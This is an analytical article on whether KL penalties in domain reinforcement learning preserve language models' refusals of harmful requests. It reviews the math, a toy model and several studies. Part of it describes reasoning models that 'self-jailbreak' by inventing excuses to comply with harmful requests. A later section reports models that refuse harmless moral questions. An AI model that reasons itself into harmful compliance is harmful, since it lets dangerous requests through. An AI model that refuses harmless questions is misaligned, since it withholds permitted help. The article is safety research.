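# KL penalties and safety prompts in domain reinforcement learning of language models

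## What does the KL penalty measure in a domain RL run?

Companies that release a language model usually train it to follow instructions and to decline some of them, such as a request for help with building a weapon. Engineers call such a model aligned. Many teams then use reinforcement learning (RL) to train an aligned model further on one field, such as mathematics, code or medicine. In this stage, called domain RL, the model writes answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored well. Domain RL often includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, a term that grows as the model's outputs drift from those of the starting model. Whether this penalty helps preserve what the aligned model had learned, including its refusals, depends on what it measures and on which prompts it is computed.

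Suppose a team has an aligned chat model and several thousand mathematics problems with known answers. The team keeps one copy of the model frozen, called the reference policy, and trains another. In RL, a policy is whatever chooses the actions, which here are tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model emits one at a time. For each problem, the model in training generates responses, called rollouts, and each rollout earns a reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives a simple example in which the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and a script extracts the final answer and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, unit tests can check the response instead. RL with automatically checked rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

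KL divergence is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a prompt x and a response y, take the probability of y under one model, divide by its probability under the other, and take the logarithm. KL is the average of that log-ratio over many responses. The average needs a source of responses, and the choice of source gives two different quantities:

- Reverse KL, written KL(trained ‖ reference), averages log[trained(y|x) / reference(y|x)] over responses sampled from the trained model.
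- Forward KL, written KL(reference ‖ trained), averages log[reference(y|x) / trained(y|x)] over responses sampled from the reference policy.

Forward and reverse KL are both zero only when the two models agree completely, but otherwise they can differ a good deal. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem by algebra half the time and by geometry half the time, and after training the model uses algebra 99% of the time. Reverse KL is then about 0.64 and forward KL about 1.61. If the model stops using geometry entirely, reverse KL rises only to 0.69, while forward KL goes to infinity. Reverse KL increases when the trained model produces things the reference policy would not, but increases much less when the trained model only stops producing something. The KL penalty in RL is almost always reverse KL, because the rollouts already come from the trained model.

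The team's goal fits in one line, here in the form that Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, use:

maximise E over x from D [ E over y from the trained model of R(x, y) − β · KL(trained(·|x) ‖ reference(·|x)) ]

D is the set of training prompts, R is the reward, and β, the KL coefficient, sets the weight of the penalty against the reward. The outer average over D covers both terms, so the penalty is computed on the same prompts as the reward. If D contains only mathematics problems, the KL term measures only the drift in how the model answers mathematics problems.

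### One training step

Most teams now use or start from an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. In that paper, domain RL with GRPO on mathematics questions raised an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%.

At each step, the trainer draws a batch of prompts from D, and the current model writes a group of rollouts for each prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question. The checker scores the rollouts, and GRPO computes each one's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one rollout in a group of four is correct, the average is 0.25, the correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem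 provides no training signal about correctness. Such a problem can then change the weights only through a separate KL term, if the recipe has one.

Next comes the comparison with the reference policy. The reference policy writes nothing here. It only reads the rollout that the trained model wrote and reports what probability it would have given to each token. Three tokens of a rollout might look like this:

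| Token | Trained model | Reference policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.60 | 0.30 | +0.69 |
| "the" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| "sum" | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.22 |

The trained model is now twice as likely to open with "So" and slightly less likely to say "sum". The log-ratios add up to 0.47, which is this fragment's contribution to the KL estimate. A single contribution can be negative, although the true average over rollouts is never negative. The fragment's penalty is 0.0005 when β is 0.001 and 0.019 when β is 0.04, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

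Finally, the optimiser updates the weights. The update makes tokens in rollouts with positive advantage more probable and tokens in rollouts with negative advantage less probable, while the penalty pulls the probabilities back towards those of the reference policy. GRPO also clips the update, so a token stops contributing to the policy gradient once its probability has moved too far from its value when the rollout was generated. Clipping limits change relative to the recent model that generated the rollout, not the reference policy, so many small updates can still move the model far from the reference.

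### Inside the reward or beside it

The penalty can enter this update at two places. In the older style, which came with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO simplifies, the trainer subtracts β times the log-ratio from the reward before it computes advantages, so a rollout that strays from the reference policy gets a lower reward. GRPO leaves the reward alone and adds β times KL to the loss, which the optimiser minimises, so the penalty has its own gradient. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call the two styles KL "in reward" and KL "as loss".

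Reasoning work moved to the second method because of response length, according to *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A penalty summed over tokens grows with the length of the response. For a 2,000-token chain of reasoning with an average log-ratio of only 0.01 per token, the sum is 20, which at β = 0.04 would take 0.8 off the reward for a correct answer. A short guess would lose almost nothing. GRPO's loss instead averages over the tokens of each response. It also estimates KL with a different formula, q − 1 − log q, where q is the reference policy's probability divided by the trained model's. This is never negative, and for the three tokens above it gives 0.22 instead of 0.47. The two formulas have the same average over many rollouts, but Shah and colleagues show that the gradient of GRPO's formula is biased when it is used in the loss.

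The placement of the KL penalty matters less for refusals than it might seem, because both styles use the same rollouts on the same prompts from D.

The same is true of the KL curve on a team's training dashboard. The curve is an average of log-ratios over the latest batch of rollouts, which in the example is all mathematics. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on post-training, Lambert says that a very large KL usually points to a bug or a broken model. But a low curve is only evidence that the model still answers mathematics problems much as the reference policy would.

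A run can log KL without penalizing it. Lambert shows a public GRPO run on the open model OLMo-2-7B, with β set to zero, in which the KL to the reference policy rises and then fluctuates over about a million episodes. Some logged quantities with KL in their name also use a baseline other than the reference policy. In the sample GRPO code in Lambert's book, the value logged as approximate KL compares the current model with the one that generated the rollouts, so it tracks the size of recent updates and could stay small throughout a run that ended far from the aligned model.

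The reference policy may also change during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports replacing the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps in the 10,400-step run that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by RL alone. Right after each replacement, the measured KL is zero, however far the policy has drifted since the start of the run. That run started from a base model without safety training, so it had no refusal behavior to lose. If a team used the same schedule with an aligned chat model, the KL after the first 400 steps would measure drift from a model already partly shaped by the mathematics training.

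### How large β is, and how often it is zero

The first RL work on language models from human preferences set a target for KL and used a controller to adjust β, raising it by up to 2% per update when KL was above the target and lowering it by up to 2% when KL was below. Lambert describes a later shift to a small constant β. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, and *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 for R1-Zero. The training library open-instruct uses a fixed 0.05. Huang and colleagues treat anything up to 0.1 as the standard regime.

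The objective has an exact solution, which *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) restates. The best policy gives each response its probability under the reference policy, multiplied by exp(R/β) and rescaled. With β = 1, a correct answer gains a factor of about 2.7 over a wrong one. With β = 0.04, the factor is about 70 billion. At such settings the best policy is nearly the reference policy with its wrong answers deleted, which *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the filtered model. If the reference policy solves a problem one time in four, the filtered model has a KL of log 4, about 1.39, on that problem. At β = 0.001 the penalty is then about 0.0014, while the average reward rises by 0.75. The usual penalty therefore does little to stop the policy from learning to answer correctly. In principle,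 it can still favour the policy nearest the reference policy among those that are equally correct.

Even this is unreliable in practice. Huang and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model at its best checkpoint, used that checkpoint as the reference policy, and continued training with different values of β. At 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the penalty only delayed a fall in accuracy on held-out competition problems. At 1.0, it prevented the fall, but the model also stopped improving. Raising β reduced reverse KL sharply and forward KL much less, as one would expect from the algebra-and-geometry example.

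Results like these have led many teams to set β to zero. DAPO (2025), an influential variant of GRPO, removed the KL term, and other recipes followed. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which starts its training with RL on mathematics, omits the penalty "to encourage exploration". *AgentMath* (2025), a recipe for mathematics models that call tools, omits it for the same reason and cites DAPO. Lambert's book lists removing the KL penalty among the common practices for reasoning models and names Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Skywork OR-1 and RAGEN as examples. It explains that runs became longer, and that a checker of right answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so the original reason for the penalty had weakened. *SAGE* (2026) describes weakening or removing the KL anchor as a prominent line of work.

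The trend extends to large agentic models, which act over many turns with tools. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed the penalty entirely, and Kimi's recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small KL term made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0.

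Some researchers still use a KL penalty. *GUI-Libra* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, compared a coefficient of 0.005 with zero and found training more stable with the penalty. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) also tried 0.005, in runs that rewarded a model for its own certainty, and the penalty slowed the runs' collapse but did not prevent it. Shah and colleagues found that asynchronous runs, in which the rollouts come from a slightly outdated model, were unstable without a penalty and steadier with one. *CARE-RFT* (2026) found larger gains on MATH without the reverse KL term, but better calibration and factuality with it. *ReToolSQL* (2026) phased the penalty out while training an instruction-tuned Gemma 4 model to write database queries. It set β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero for the rest of training, and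 got about 2% better accuracy than with zero throughout.

None of these works counts recipes, so the share that set β = 0 is unknown. It now seems to be an ordinary choice for RLVR, and perhaps the default for large agentic runs. Runs that keep a penalty often seem to give it a weight of 0.005 or less. The arguments for and against the penalty are mostly about exploration, stability and accuracy, so a team could decide whether to use one without considering refusals.

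Other mechanisms still limit the update when the KL penalty is dropped. Clipping remains, and Lambert describes newer methods in GLM-5 and Kimi that discard the gradient from tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the model in training and the model that generated the rollouts. These mechanisms keep the model close to its own recent versions. With β at zero, nothing in the objective explicitly keeps it close to the aligned model, even on the mathematics prompts.

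## Why does the penalty not constrain refusals when no harmful prompt is sampled?

If the training prompts include no harmful requests, the model's refusals can change even when β is high enough for the KL penalty to keep the model near the reference policy on mathematics. The objective does not depend on how the model answers prompts outside D, the set of training prompts. Training on mathematics can still change those answers because the same weights produce every answer.

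### Prompts with zero weight

It helps to write the objective as a sum over all possible prompts:

J = sum over x of D(x) · [ E over y from the trained model of R(x, y) − β · KL(trained(·|x) ‖ reference(·|x)) ]

Here D(x) is the probability of drawing prompt x. In a mathematics run, D(x) is zero for a request for help with building a weapon, so the whole bracket, including the penalty, is multiplied by zero for that prompt. Two policies that answer every mathematics problem identically therefore have the same J, even if one refuses the weapon request 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Increasing β doesn't change this, because β is inside the bracket and is multiplied by zero too.

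The standard derivation of the best policy has the same limit. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on human preferences without a separate reward model, rewrites the objective as an average over the prompts in D. For each prompt, it takes the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy reweighted by exp(R/β). The average is lowest when the two distributions match on every prompt in D, and the paper states its solution only for those prompts. The policy's responses to any other prompt do not affect the average.

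This gap predates RL on language models. The theory behind *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), a forerunner of PPO, limits KL at every state an agent could be in, while the practical algorithm limits the average KL over sampled states. The two versions performed similarly in experiments, but good performance on a task is little evidence of how an agent would behave in states it never visits.

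In one control problem, the consequences can be worked out exactly. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander et al., 2024) studies controllers that steer a system by applying a fixed matrix to its current state. When the starting states used in training do not span the whole space, infinitely many controllers reach the lowest training cost. They all agree on the training states but differ arbitrarily in the directions orthogonal to them. Which one training finds depends on the algorithm and the system. If trajectories from the training states explore too little, policy gradient learns nothing useful about the unseen states. In a system the paper constructs to encourage exploration, it can extrapolate to them perfectly.

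Their problem has no KL penalty and no language model, so it is only formally similar. Still, a rollout on an algebra prompt rarely contains a weapon request, so this kind of exploration would probably do little to preserve refusals.

### How mathematics updates reach other prompts

Training on an objective that doesn't include refusals does not necessarily change them. If the policy were a lookup table with a separate row of response probabilities for each prompt, the row for the weapon request would have a gradient of zero because D(x) is zero. That row would keep its starting values throughout training, so the model would refuse the request as often as it did before, even with β = 0.

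A neural network has no separate rows. Let h be a harmful prompt and y a refusal of it. After one small training step, the log-probability of that refusal changes by roughly

Δ log π(y|h) ≈ η · average over x from D and rollouts y′ of [ A(x, y′) · ⟨∇log π(y|h), ∇log π(y′|x)⟩ ]

Here π is the trained model, η is the learning rate, and A(x, y′) is the training signal for the rollout, with the KL penalty already subtracted. The angle brackets are a dot product between two gradients with respect to the weights. Making the mathematics rollout more likely also makes the refusal more likely if the dot product is positive, and less likely if it is negative. If it is zero, the step does not change the refusal's probability to first order.

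*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives a token-by-token version of this expression for RL with a KL penalty. The dot products in it form a matrix called the empirical neural tangent kernel. The sum runs over training prompts only, and the penalty enters only through the adjusted rewards on those prompts. The harmful prompt therefore matters only through its overlap with the mathematics prompts. No term in the sum measures how far the refusal has moved or pulls it back.

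A mathematics problem and a weapon request seem likely to have somewhat similar features, the internal vectors from which a model computes its next token. Tomihari found that the average cosine similarity between the features of different samples was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, with lowest values of 0.25 and 0.04. These figures describe samples in general, so the two prompts could be less similar than the averages.

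The same analysis suggests one way refusals might weaken. Tomihari splits the kernel into two parts, the first of which depends only on feature similarity. If no two feature vectors have a negative dot product, this part of a rewarded update raises the sampled token more than any other, whatever the context. Suppose rewarded mathematics answers tend to open with "Let's". This part of the update then also favours "Let's" over "I'm sorry" as the opening of an answer to a weapon request. The second part of the kernel depends on the context in a more complex way and could cancel the effect. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on over-refusal, applies a single-example form of the expression to the first token of each response, where it is easiest to compute.

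*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes, for models that handle images as well as text, that the dot product is symmetric. If a step towards a mathematics answer makes a refusal less likely, an equal step towards the refusal makes the mathematics answer less likely by the same amount. The paper also cites evidence that the relative influence of one input on another stays roughly stable during fine-tuning, so a team might hope to measure the interference only once, before the run.

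Refusals may weaken even if the training gradient starts with almost no overlap with the directions that matter for them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case. Because the training loss is curved, its gradient turns as the weights move, and it can turn towards those directions. Under the paper's conditions, movement in those directions grows at least with the square of training time early in the run, and the loss of alignment grows at least with the fourth power. The experiments use SFT and do not test the fourth-power law directly, because the curvature term required too much computation.

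They also prove a result about the loss of a skill, such as refusing, which they measure by the fall in the log-probability of ideal responses. If the starting model already gives ideal responses, this loss equals the forward KL on that skill's own prompts. A team that wants to preserve refusals would therefore want to limit forward KL on harmful prompts, but the usual penalty limits reverse KL on mathematics prompts.

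Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that low first-order overlap gives only partial protection in SFT. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless examples raised its rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests from 6% to 76%. When they chose the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of a harmful dataset, the rate still reached 53%. These numbers may not carry over to domain RL, which trains a model on its own rollouts rather than on text from elsewhere.

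Their follow-up experiments suggest that refusals weaken in the last layers, which every response passes through. In one fine-tuned model, replacing the final-layer activations with those from the aligned model it was trained from restored 97% of the original margin of refusal tokens over compliance tokens. The earlier layers still carried a refusal signal, but a stronger compliance signal outweighed it. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) also offers interference through shared weights as one explanation for drift after SFT, although it finds that RLVR leaves alignment stable.

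### A model with two weights

A toy model with invented numbers shows how small the penalty can be while refusals of harmful prompts fall sharply. The model refuses a prompt with probability σ(w·φ), where φ is the prompt's two features, w is the model's two weights, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. The first feature could represent "looks like a task to solve" and the second "looks dangerous". A mathematics problem has features (1, 0) and a harmful prompt has features (0.3, 1). The weights start at (−6, 4).

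At the start, the model refuses the mathematics problem with probability σ(−6), about 0.25%, and the harmful prompt with probability σ(2.2), about 90%. Now move the first weight from −6 to −16:

| Prompt | Refusal before | Refusal after | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | 0.25% | 0.00001% | 0.0025 |
| Harmful prompt | 90% | 31% | 1.0 |

Only the KL in the first row enters the penalty. With β = 0.04, the penalty subtracts about 0.0001 from a reward of 1. The KL on the harmful prompt is about 400 times as large as the KL in the first row, but it does not affect training.

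Moving the weight further barely increases the KL divergence on the mathematics problem. At −30, the model would refuse the harmful prompt less than 1% of the time, but reverse KL on the mathematics problem would still be about 0.0025. Lowering the weight more cannot raise it further, because the model rarely refused the mathematics problem to begin with and is only losing those few refusals. Forward KL on the mathematics problem keeps growing, but it is still only 0.022 at −16.

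Training can leave a behaviour unchanged even when the penalty does not constrain it, as the second weight shows. Cutting this weight from 4 to 0 would lower refusal of the harmful prompt from 90% to 14%, while the KL on the mathematics problem would be exactly zero. But the mathematics problem's second feature is zero, so its gradient for that weight is also zero. Domain RL would therefore leave the weight at 4, just as it would leave an unsampled prompt's row in a lookup table unchanged. The first weight affects both prompts. Lowering it by 10 reduces the score w·φ by 10 for the mathematics problem and by 3 for the harmful prompt, which is enough to lower refusal of the harmful prompt from 90% to 31%.

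The example shows only what the penalty permits, so it doesn't predict what RL will do. If answering the mathematics problem earns 1 and refusing earns 0, the reward does push the first weight down. But the push is proportional to how often the model refuses mathematics, which starts at about one time in 400 and then shrinks. Plain gradient ascent with a learning rate of 1 would need almost nine million steps to bring the weight to −16. In a real network, many other updates also change the shared weights, and they could strengthen or weaken refusals.

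### A theory of why safety might survive

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, offer a theoretical argument that RLVR with a KL penalty preserves safety. They model each response as following one of a finite number of paths, which are roughly patterns of answering. For a given prompt, they assume that the path r fixes the probability of success, g(r), and the probability that the response is safe, s(r). They then derive four results:

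- **The optimum.** The best policy has the same form as in the previous section, with paths in place of responses and f(r) = exp(g(r)/β) as the factor. This form is called an exponential tilt.
- **A covariance bound.** The expected safety of the best policy differs from that of the reference policy by at most |Cov(s, f)| / E[f], where both the covariance and the average are over the reference policy's paths.
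- **Invariance.** If success and safety are statistically independent across those paths, expected safety does not change at all.
- **A worst case.** Without independence, the change is at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the best policy and the reference policy. This is another measure of the distance between two distributions, and it grows quickly when one of them favours paths that are rare in the other.

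The proof of the covariance bound gives an equality, so the formula is the exact size of the change. At the usual values of β, a slight link between reward and unsafe behaviour is enough to reduce safety severely. Suppose the reference policy answers a medical question carefully half the time and recklessly half the time. Careful answers are always safe and pass the checker 50% of the time, while reckless answers are never safe and pass 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, reckless answers become about 2.7 times as likely as careful ones, and expected safety falls from 50% to 27%. With β = 0.001, which Cho and colleagues used for their 32-billion-parameter model, the factor is e^100 and expected safety falls to practically zero.

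The worst-case bound is often too loose to be useful. When β is small, the best policy is close to the filtered model from the previous section, which gives no wrong answers. If each path either always succeeds or always fails, the chi-squared divergence is then about 1/p − 1, where p is the probability that the reference policy solves the problem. For a problem it solves one time in four, the bound is about 1.73. Safety is a probability and cannot change by more than 1, so the bound is informative only on problems the reference policy solves more than half the time.

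### What the theorems imply for harmful prompts

The results are stated for each prompt separately, but their proof determines the optimal policy only for prompts with positive weight in D. It uses the fact that KL is an average over prompts from D to maximise the objective one prompt at a time. A prompt with zero weight doesn't affect the objective, so the tilted policy for that prompt is only one of infinitely many that achieve the same objective value.

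The most natural reading of the invariance result depends on whether D contains harmful prompts. Cho and colleagues suggest that a well-designed reward, such as one that is zero outside the targeted tasks, makes success and safety independent. Suppose every response to a harmful prompt earns zero reward. If D contains that prompt and β is above zero, only the KL term is left, so the unique optimum is to match the reference policy exactly, which fully preserves refusals. This holds even if the prompt is rare, although its small weight may make the penalty's effect weak in practice. If D does not contain the prompt, the objective has neither a reward nor a KL term for it. Applying the invariance result in that case assumes that the penalty keeps the model close to the reference policy on harmful prompts, which is the point in dispute.

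The chi-squared bound holds for any policy, not just the optimal one. But for a harmful prompt outside D, it limits the change in safety only in terms of how far the model's responses to that prompt shift, and nothing in the objective limits that shift.

The invariance result holds outside D for a lookup table that starts as a copy of the reference policy. But the table would keep its refusals even with β = 0, so the KL penalty is not the reason it keeps them.

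Even on prompts in D, a real training run may not reach the theorem's optimum. Maximising the objective separately for each prompt requires a model flexible enough to match the best answer on all of them at once. Cho and colleagues assume this flexibility by using a family of policies that contains the optimum. Their training runs also used early stopping.

Most of the tested RLVR models were trained with GRPO, and *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that GRPO does not settle on the exponential tilt. Ignoring clipping, its stable policies multiply each response's reference probability by 1/(1 − a/β), where a is the amount by which the response's expected advantage exceeds the average. This factor still depends only on the reward, so independence would still imply invariance, but the covariance formula would need the new factor in place of f. The equation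 applies only to questions sampled in training, so like the exponential tilt, it does not determine how the model responds to harmful prompts that training never samples.

Vojnovic and Yun also find that the gradient of GRPO's penalty matches that of forward KL, not reverse KL. In the two-weight example, the forward KL gradient would on average pull the first weight back from −16 much more strongly than the reverse KL gradient would. But almost all of that pull would come from rollouts in which the model refuses the mathematics problem. At −16, the model refuses in about one of every nine million rollouts, so an ordinary run would probably never sample a refusal.

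Cho and colleagues also report experiments in which harmfulness barely changed after RLVR. Their theorems cannot explain that result for harmful prompts that training never sampled. More likely, the mathematics and code updates interfered little with refusals in those runs.

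## Do refusals weaken after domain RL without harmful prompts?

In the experiments that began with an aligned chat model, domain RL mostly preserved refusals of plain harmful requests, although some models refused slightly less often. Studies of reasoning models report much larger losses, but most of those models learned to reason through SFT, including SFT on a stronger model's responses (distillation). RL did cause a large loss in search agents, in a situation that ordinary refusal tests don't cover.

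### The RLVR experiments

Cho and colleagues compared six RLVR models from the Qwen2.5 family with the models they were trained from. They trained three of the six themselves, all on mathematics, with a KL coefficient β of 0.0001 at 7 billion parameters and 0.001 at 32 billion. In the text, they give the training data as GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but in their table of settings they list the harder MATH set. Neither dataset contains harmful requests. The other three models were public releases: two mathematics models from SimpleRL-Zoo, and CodeR1, which was trained to write code.

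For comparison they tested two SFT models, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, which learned from written-out reasoning. Every model answered the same 1,418 prompts from five sets:

- I-BeaverTails has 1,000 harmful prompts on a broad range of subjects.
- I-CoNa has 178 instructions to produce hate speech.
- I-PhysicalSafety has 100 unsafe instructions about physical risks.
- Q-Harm has 100 harmful questions.
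- I-Controversial has 40 prompts on polarising subjects such as immigration.

Two automatic judges rate the answers. One scores harmfulness from 0 to 4. The other, the HarmBench classifier, labels each answer as harmful or not, and the share labeled harmful is the harmfulness rate. Neither measures refusal directly, so a muddled or useless answer can be rated harmless.

Cho and colleagues compared each trained model with its starting model and pooled the differences. The harmfulness rate fell by an average of 0.032 after RLVR (95% confidence interval for the change, −0.041 to −0.023) and rose by 0.2475 after SFT. The 0-to-4 score moved in the same directions, changing by −0.019 after RLVR and +0.828 after SFT. They concluded that RLVR maintains safety guardrails while SFT erodes them.

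### What the average hides

The six RLVR runs did not all start from aligned models. Three started from aligned chat models, known as instruct models. One started from a model with pretraining only, and two from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that answered most harmful prompts. Their results by model look quite different from the average:

| Starting model | RLVR run | Harmful rate on I-BeaverTails | Change over all five sets |
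|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics | 9.9% → 15.7% | +4.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics | 14.3% → 17.1% | +2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code (CodeR1) | 14.3% → 14.9% | +0.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 26.1% → 28.2% | +2.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 62.6% → 52.6% | −8.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% → 38.0% | −20.4 points |

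The last column weights each set by its number of prompts, and its average is the reported fall of about 3.2 points. The whole fall comes from the two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The other four runs average a rise of 2.4 points, and the three of them that started from instruct models average a rise of 2.3. A model that answers 63% of harmful prompts has much more room to improve than one that answers 10%, so a large fall in the first can cancel a real rise in the second when they are averaged together.

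The statistical test has the same problem because it only tests whether the pooled average rose. The p-value of 1.000 for the harmfulness rate means the data show no sign of a rise in the average, but the rate could still have risen in individual models.

For the 32-billion-parameter instruct model, the rise on I-BeaverTails is too large to be due to chance in which prompts were included. It is almost four standard errors, even without accounting for both models having answered the same prompts. The other judge's score also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35. But this is one training run, and a second run with a different random seed might have given a different result. The rise is also confined to I-BeaverTails. On the four smaller sets, the rate changed by at most 2.5 points in either direction, which is one prompt in the smallest set.

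The evidence for the two 7-billion-parameter instruct runs is weaker. The mathematics run's rise on I-BeaverTails is less than two standard errors on either judge. After the code run, the harmfulness rate barely changed, while the score improved from 1.45 to 1.20.

It is also unclear whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B became safer. In the run with REINFORCE++, an RL algorithm related to PPO, the harmfulness rate on I-BeaverTails fell by about 25 points, but the score fell only from 2.90 to 2.76 out of 4. HarmBench's instructions exclude vague or very short answers, so part of the drop in the rate could come from less useful answers rather than more refusals. The run's starting model is also uncertain. Cho and colleagues treat the run as a descendant of Qwen2.5-Math-7B in their model list and pooled result, but put it under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in their table of mathematics scores. If the table were right,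 the pooled change would be a rise of about 4.3 points.

RLVR also raised harmfulness less than SFT when the models started from the same one, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The harmfulness rate rose by 4 points after RLVR, compared with 15 in OpenThinker and 34 in s1.1, the two SFT models. But the SFT models also learned far more. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the starting model scored 13.3%. The RLVR model scored 16.7%, which is one more problem, while OpenThinker scored 60.0% and s1.1 scored 53.3%. After RLVR, the 7-billion-parameter instruct model gained two problems on AIME and lost a point on each of the two easier benchmarks. Cho and colleagues stopped their runs early, so refusals may have held up partly because the models had changed so little.

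### Self-jailbreaking

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) reports a much more alarming result. Nine reasoning models gave harmful answers between 60% and 95% of the time on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 plainly harmful requests, compared with less than 5% for the non-reasoning baselines. Nobody had tried to trick the models, and their reasoning training had covered harmless subjects such as mathematics and code.

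Yong and Bach found a pattern in the models' written reasoning that they call self-jailbreaking. The reasoning identifies a request as harmful but then includes an excuse for helping anyway, such as an assumption that the user has a good reason or that the question is hypothetical. This pattern appeared in 20% to 60% of the successful cases, depending on the model, so it does not explain all of the harmful answers.

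The models could still recognize harmful requests. When Yong and Bach had three of them classify the StrongREJECT prompts, the models labelled 95% to 99% as unsafe. In s1.1-7B, an SFT model, the researchers also measured two directions in the internal activations, one that tracks compliance and one that tracks the perceived harmfulness of the request. After a self-jailbreaking sentence, in which the model gives an excuse for complying, the compliance measure rose by 3.1 and the harmfulness measure fell by 2.9. Both measures barely changed when the researchers made the model rewrite the sentence without the excuse. This resembles Guo and colleagues' finding that a refusal signal can survive SFT without determining the model's response.

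Whether RL produces this is another matter, because most of the nine models did not get their reasoning from RL:

- Five learned by SFT: three sizes of s1.1 and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.
- Phi-4-mini-reasoning had both SFT and RL, and the test does not separate them.
- Yong and Bach list the training method of rStar-Coder-Qwen3-0.6B as unknown.
- They list Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B and UniReason-Qwen3-14B as RL models.

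Yong and Bach compare Nemotron with a Qwen instruct model, but they acknowledge in a footnote that Nemotron's RL began from a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, which was itself derived from the Qwen model. The distilled models in the study also had high rates of harmful answers, so Nemotron may well have lost its refusals before RL started. Their list of models does not show whether Nemotron's training had a KL penalty.

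UniReason is probably weak evidence that domain RL weakens refusals, because it was trained from Qwen3-14B-Base, which has pretraining but no chat alignment. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained it with GRPO for 140 steps on 47,000 mathematics problems, with the KL coefficient set to zero. Yong and Bach's baseline was probably the aligned chat version, since a pretrained model would be unlikely to keep harmful answers below 5%. (Qwen2.5-7B, also only pretrained, gave harmful answers to 26% of Cho and colleagues' prompts.) If so, UniReason had few refusals to lose, and its high rate of harmful answers shows only that mathematics RL did not add refusals.

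So none of the nine models is an example of an aligned chat model losing its refusals through RL alone. Huan and colleagues compared RL with SFT from the same starting model, but they measured general abilities, not refusals. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, the starting model scored 69.2%, the RL model 70.0% and the two SFT models about 42%. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen and colleagues also found less forgetting after RL than after SFT.

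### An audit across six kinds of behaviour

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning models with instruct models on safety, toxicity, stereotyping, moral judgement, privacy, and questions about recent events. Its most striking result is that the safety score, the share of harmful requests that did not get a harmful answer, fell from 80% to 20%. That test compared instruct models only with distilled ones, so this is not an RL result.

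The audit does have results for models it classes as RL-trained, on the other kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Instruct models | RL models | SFT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity when told to avoid it | 13.5% | 20.9% | 40.9% |
| Agreement with stereotypes, ordinary prompt | 4.9% | 14.4% | 4.5% |
| Refusal of harmless moral questions | 0.5% | 15.8% | 82.7% |
| Declining questions about events after training | 24.5% | 16.7% | 77.4% |

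The RL models were more toxic and agreed with stereotypes more often than the instruct models. They refused more harmless moral questions but fewer questions about events they could not know about. The audit did not test the RL models on harmful requests, so the table has no row for them.

It is unclear how much RL contributed to this. One of the RL models, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, was trained with RL on mathematics, starting from the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The others in the audit's model list are two versions of Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model whose training was not limited to RL in one field. Kini and colleagues compare them all with instruct models, so the differences include the effects of any distillation or other earlier training. Their model descriptions do not give KL coefficients.

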